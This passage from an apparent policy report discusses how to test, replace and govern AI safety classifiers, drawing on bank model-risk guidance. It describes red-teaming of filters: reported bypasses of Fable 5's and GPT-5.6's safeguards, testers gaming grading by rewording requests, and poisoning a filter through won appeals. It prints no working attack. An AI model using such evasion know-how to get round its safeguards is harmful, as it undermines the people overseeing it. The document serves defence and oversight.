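Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) announced a new cybersecurity classifier for Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around the old one. The new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, which is a much narrower achievement than 99% recall, and it flags more harmless requests during routine coding. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, which is the right comparison, but Anthropic published only CAISI's general judgment that both were extraordinarily strong.

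In August, by contrast, Anthropic loosened a filter. Fable 5 had launched with nearly all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced these diversions by about 85% in testing. The company says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no figure for the change in the miss rate.

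This update also shows that swap sets are harder to interpret when the policy changes along with the filter. Anthropic had rewritten the constitution to allow more harmless biology, so many disagreements between the two filters would reflect that change. A reviewer using the old policy would count each newly permitted question as a miss, while one using the new policy would count the old filter's block as a mistake even though it followed the policy at the time. The developer has to judge both filters under one policy and should count the disagreements explained by the policy change separately.

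Neither announcement includes red-teaming counts that could be added to the table above. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on evaluations that somebody built. The same caution applies to claims that a new filter is better than the one in use.

### A test for replacing a filter

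The following design combines the parts that work:

1. **Fix the promotion rule first.** The rule might require the challenger to refuse no more harmless exchanges than the champion and to win the review of disagreements on missed harm. It might also require that red-teamers don't find a serious weakness much faster than in the champion. If the challenger's purpose is to save money, the rule should specify how much additional missed harm would be too much.
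2. **Run the challenger in shadow.** The developer sets both thresholds to the same refusal rate on recent harmless traffic, then lets both filters score everything for about two weeks. At a million exchanges a day, the two filters in the example would disagree about 4,500 times.
3. **Review a random sample of the disagreements.** Reviewers should see the whole exchange, including any answer that the champion prevented, but not which filter objected. Separate counts for each topic matter, because a filter can improve on cybersecurity while getting worse on biology.
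4. **Attack both filters with equal effort.** The developer randomly assigns testers to a filter and gives both groups the same model, questions, bounties, hours and information.
5. **Launch in stages.** For the first week or so, a small share of accounts gets both filters, and either can block. This confirms that the blocking works and that the refusal rate matches the shadow run, without giving attackers a weaker arm to find.

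Testing both filters with equal effort includes giving testers the same access to each. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers unprotected versions of a model, details of the safeguards and the classifier's scores. If testers had that help only against the new filter, it would look worse than the one in use.

Testers should also try each attack that succeeds against one filter, unchanged, on the other. This takes little effort and shows whether the two share a weakness, but it can't show which is more robust, because an attack designed for the filter in use will work better on that filter. The number of attacks that each filter's own testers found should count for more in judging robustness.

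Counts of successful attacks can also mislead. Sharma and colleagues found that testers behind the strongest reports in the first red-teaming had mostly exploited the grading, by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that met many criteria. Someone should therefore read the successful attacks as well as counting them.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks would help to weigh the weaknesses found in each filter. It scores how far an attack takes someone beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily it can be put to use and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. By this scale, a challenger with three minor weaknesses could reasonably replace a champion with one critical weakness.

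Once the new filter has taken over, the old one can run in shadow for a few weeks. If attackers find a request that the new filter passes and the old one would have stopped, the disagreement will appear in the logs.

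## What does bank-style model governance add?

Careful tests of a new filter achieve little if nobody outside the team that built it checks the results, or if the people who check can't delay the launch. Banks deal with this through model governance, much of which would suit safety filters, particularly keeping a record of every model and every exception to its decisions. But two parts fit badly. Banks check a model against real outcomes, which filter developers seldom see, and they review it yearly, which is too slow when people try to get past a filter every day.

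### What US supervisors ask of banks

From 2011 to April 2026, the main US guidance on models was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, divide the validation it called for into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** is whether the data, assumptions and design suit the model's purpose.
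- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's predictions with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as customers and markets change.

Banks also keep a model inventory, a list of the models they use or are developing. They are expected to have "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get faults fixed.

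### The April 2026 rewrite

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps all of these elements but describes them more briefly, and is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

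According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new model risk guidance for banks no longer covers reporting lines, annual policy reviews and the analysis of overrides in detail. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces new content, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out actions. The agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of both. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies don't appear to have issued it by early December.

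The OCC published its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on November 4. The title is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence, which follows an executive order. The framework isn't binding either, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.

### Would a safety filter count as a model?

SR 26-2 is guidance for banks, so whether it covers filters matters directly only when a bank uses one, for instance on a customer chatbot. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A filter that returns a probability of harm seems to fit this definition. But most filters are language models, and the guidance's exclusion of "generative" models doesn't specify whether the word describes how a model was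 built or what it does.

Merrison, of the software vendor Tetrate, places a language-model classifier for customer identity checks outside the guidance in FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026). Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) that the guidance now applies narrowly to "traditional models and basic AI applications". Her role gives the statement some weight, but it doesn't settle what counts as basic.

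Whether a filter is in scope probably depends on how it works. The linear probe in Anthropic's production system is probably in scope because it is a simple statistical model, even though its inputs come from a generative one. A filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is probably out of scope. A language model that returns only a score is hard to classify.

The OCC (2026) suggests judging a system's risk by the consequences of failure, the authority it has and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, a filter that blocks weapons requests is high-risk however it was built.

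A bank can also validate a model that the guidance does not cover. The Risk.net article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating generative models by default before the agencies withdrew SR 11-7.

SR 26-2 defines model risk only in terms of "adverse financial consequences", so a developer that borrowed it would have to change that definition. If a filter let through instructions for a poison, most of the harm would fall on strangers and might never appear in the developer's accounts.

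### What governs filters in late 2026

The nearest equivalent to a bank's model policy is a developer's safety framework, in which the company commits to certain safeguards once its models become capable enough to be dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says developers generally adopted such frameworks from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Under its framework, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers against requests about biological and other weapons, because the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant capability level.

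Government institutes test some filters before launch, but this remains voluntary in the United States. CRA notes that a June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary federal access to models before release and avoids mandatory licensing.

Some duties are legally binding. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. But neither law sets a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate for a filter.

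On paper, the leading AI developers now have some duties that are stricter than those SR 26-2 places on banks, but banks have examiners who regularly inspect them and can act under other laws. The EU Act is also more specific about credit. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with duties that include logging and human oversight. Under a delay that EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in May 2026, these duties will apply from December 2027. A safety filter comes under the Act mainly as one of the safeguards around a general-purpose model.

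### Inventory

An inventory for filters would list every version in use, its threshold, its owner, the models it protects and every route by which traffic can bypass it. Developers keep such records internally, if at all. The public has to rely on model cards, which usually accompany a new model and describe its safeguards but can soon go out of date. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, after the model's launch, so a description written at launch would no longer match the filter in use.

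Anthropic left 133 million contractor exchanges unfiltered, roughly 400,000 a day for almost a year. A list of exempt routes with an owner and an expiry date for each might have exposed the mistake, because somebody would have had to renew the exemption. Comparing the number of exchanges answered with the number scored each day would be better still, because it works even when nobody knows that the exemption exists.

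The Federal Reserve also recommends assessing the combined risk from models that share data, methods or assumptions, which is easy to overlook when a developer uses several filters. In the swap-set example, the champion misses 30 of every 100 harmful exchanges and the challenger misses 20. If their mistakes were independent, 6 would get past both filters, but 15 do. Shared training data is one likely reason for such an overlap. Claude models wrote the training prompts for some of Anthropic's filters, and a grader from the same family might have the same blind spots. The inventory should therefore record which model wrote each filter's training data and which one graded its tests.

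### Conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis

A bank's validator can examine a scorecard one characteristic at a time. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend characteristics that move risk in one direction, such as income, where a higher value generally means a better score. The words of a request have no such order, but SR 26-2 allows other evidence, including interpretability measures and comparison with other models. A reviewer can also test a filter's assumptions directly, for instance by checking that adding a page of harmless text to a harmful request doesn't lower its score much.

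For filters, the developer's researchers and the people they pay to attack the system do much of this work. In one documented case, Anthropic replaced separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads both, after testers found a conceptual flaw in the first design. It assumed that requests and answers could each be judged largely on their own, and testers found the flaw only after that design was finished.

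Outcomes analysis transfers less well. SR 26-2 recommends it as a check on models that rely heavily on expert judgment. But a filter's outcome, unlike a loan repayment, is usually another judgment made under the same written policy. If the policy wrongly treats some kind of request as harmless, the filter, the grader and the reviewer may all make the same mistake, and the analysis will find no error. The nearest published equivalent is OpenAI's estimates of how often its models misbehave in production, which also depend on a language model's judgment.

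A developer can partly make up for this by asking outside specialists to judge a sample of exchanges without showing them the policy. Misuse investigations also provide a few real outcomes. When the developer learns that somebody used its model in an attack, it can look up the filter's score for every exchange in the case. These cases are too few and too unusual to estimate the filter's recall, but they can expose a mistake in the policy.

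### Effective challenge

Government testers come closest to providing effective challenge for filters. The British testers who repeatedly got past GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch clearly had the expertise, and they don't work for OpenAI, though they depend on it for access. They also had some influence, since OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks they reported, but the company still decided whether to launch.

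A developer could strengthen its model review by giving someone outside the product team the authority to delay a launch, and by recording the reasons whenever management overrules that person. SR 26-2 puts less emphasis on this kind of independence than SR 11-7 did, and treats the rigor of the review as more important than who reports to whom. That may be reasonable for a bank with examiners, but an AI developer under pressure to release a model needs a formal separation between reviewers and the product team more than a bank does.

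### Annual reviews and event-based triggers

SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that this style of governance assumes a validated model will produce stable outputs until the next review. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) says that this governance also assumes that models have fixed parameters, work in isolation and can be tested against historical data, and that generative AI violates all three assumptions.

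The point about parameters doesn't apply to every filter. A filter can stay the same between releases and still become less effective, because the attacks change. Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds 100 times a day, and only the annual review would uncover it. On average, it would work for about six months and let through about 18,000 harmful exchanges, compared with 1,200 if the developer repaired the filter in 12 days.

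The obvious reply is to review a filter whenever something important happens. Bank guidance leaves room for this. SR 26-2 lets the timing of validation depend on how often and how much a model changes, and the OCC's framework takes a similar view of generative AI. Morrison Foerster's summary adds that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. For a filter, the triggers might look like this:

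| Event | What to review |
|---|---|
| Someone reports a universal jailbreak | Recall on variations of the attack, and old traffic for earlier uses |
| The developer updates the model that the filter protects | Results on the fixed test set, and the refusal rate |
| The written policy changes | Labels in the test set, and the threshold |
| Blocks on one topic rise above their control limit | A sample of those blocks, and of passed exchanges on the same topic |
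| Someone requests an exemption | Who needs it, what still protects those users, and when it ends |

Urgent repairs need their own rule. SR 26-2 accepts that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. CRA also recommends a deadline for putting things right. A developer could handle an urgent jailbreak repair the same way, by launching it at once and requiring the full tests within, say, two weeks.

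The yearly review is still useful because some problems build up without setting off a trigger. For example, a team may not have revisited the refusal budget since the filter was much worse, or checked whether an old exemption is still needed.

### How much should a developer publish?

Attackers could use a full validation report on a filter to learn which topics it handles badly and which disguises work. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but it isn't an argument against bank-style review, because banks don't normally publish their validation reports. They show them to examiners, who keep them confidential.

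However, secrecy can let an exaggerated claim about a filter go unchallenged for years, because nobody outside the company can examine the filter. Nasr and colleagues could show that 12 defences were far weaker than reported partly because those defences were public.

Confidential review lets outsiders check a safety filter without publishing details that could help people evade it. Anthropic already gives government testers details of its safeguards that the public doesn't see. Developers that sign the EU's AI code of practice send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, and they can omit details from their published summaries if disclosing them would weaken their safeguards.

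The public should get more than a general assurance like the one Anthropic published about CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards. The company could also have published the version tested, the hours spent, the kinds of harm covered and the number of unresolved serious findings, none of which would help an attacker much. The successful prompts and the results for the weakest topics should stay confidential, at least until the developer has fixed the filter.

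### Keeping a record of overrides

An override occurs when a person goes against the model's decision. In lending, a loan officer may approve an applicant who scored below the cut-off or reject one who scored above it. SR 11-7 advised banks to record the reasons for each override and track the results. If staff override a model often, or if their overrides consistently improve on its decisions, the model probably needs work. SR 26-2 doesn't discuss overrides in detail, but that is no reason to give up the practice of recording and tracking them.

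Filters have overrides too: a reviewer can dismiss a flag, restore a banned account or act on an exchange that the filter passed. About 3.3% of the appeals against Anthropic's bans in the second half of 2025 succeeded. That figure doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, because most banned users never appealed. The company's totals also don't show which safeguards caused the mistakes.

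The reasons for overrides are more useful than the total number. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 blocked exchanges in a month and reverse 400, or 4%. If 300 of those reversals come from 500 toxicology questions, the filter is wrong about 60% of the toxicology questions it blocks and about 1% of everything else, so the developer knows to fix how it handles toxicology. To find such patterns, the developer needs to store the filter's version, the score, the threshold, the topic and the reviewer's reason with every override.

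Reviewers also make mistakes, and a persuasive attacker may talk one of them into restoring an account. A second reviewer should therefore judge a random sample of cases, including some where the first reviewer agreed with the filter, without knowing the first decision. The developer can also check whether the filter flags restored accounts again more often than it flags other accounts, much as a bank checks whether applicants its staff approved despite a failing score repaid their loans.

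Overturned blocks make good training examples because they are harmless requests that are hard for the filter to classify. But the developer should add them to the training data only after the second review. Otherwise, an attacker who wins an appeal could help train the next version of the filter to let the same request through.
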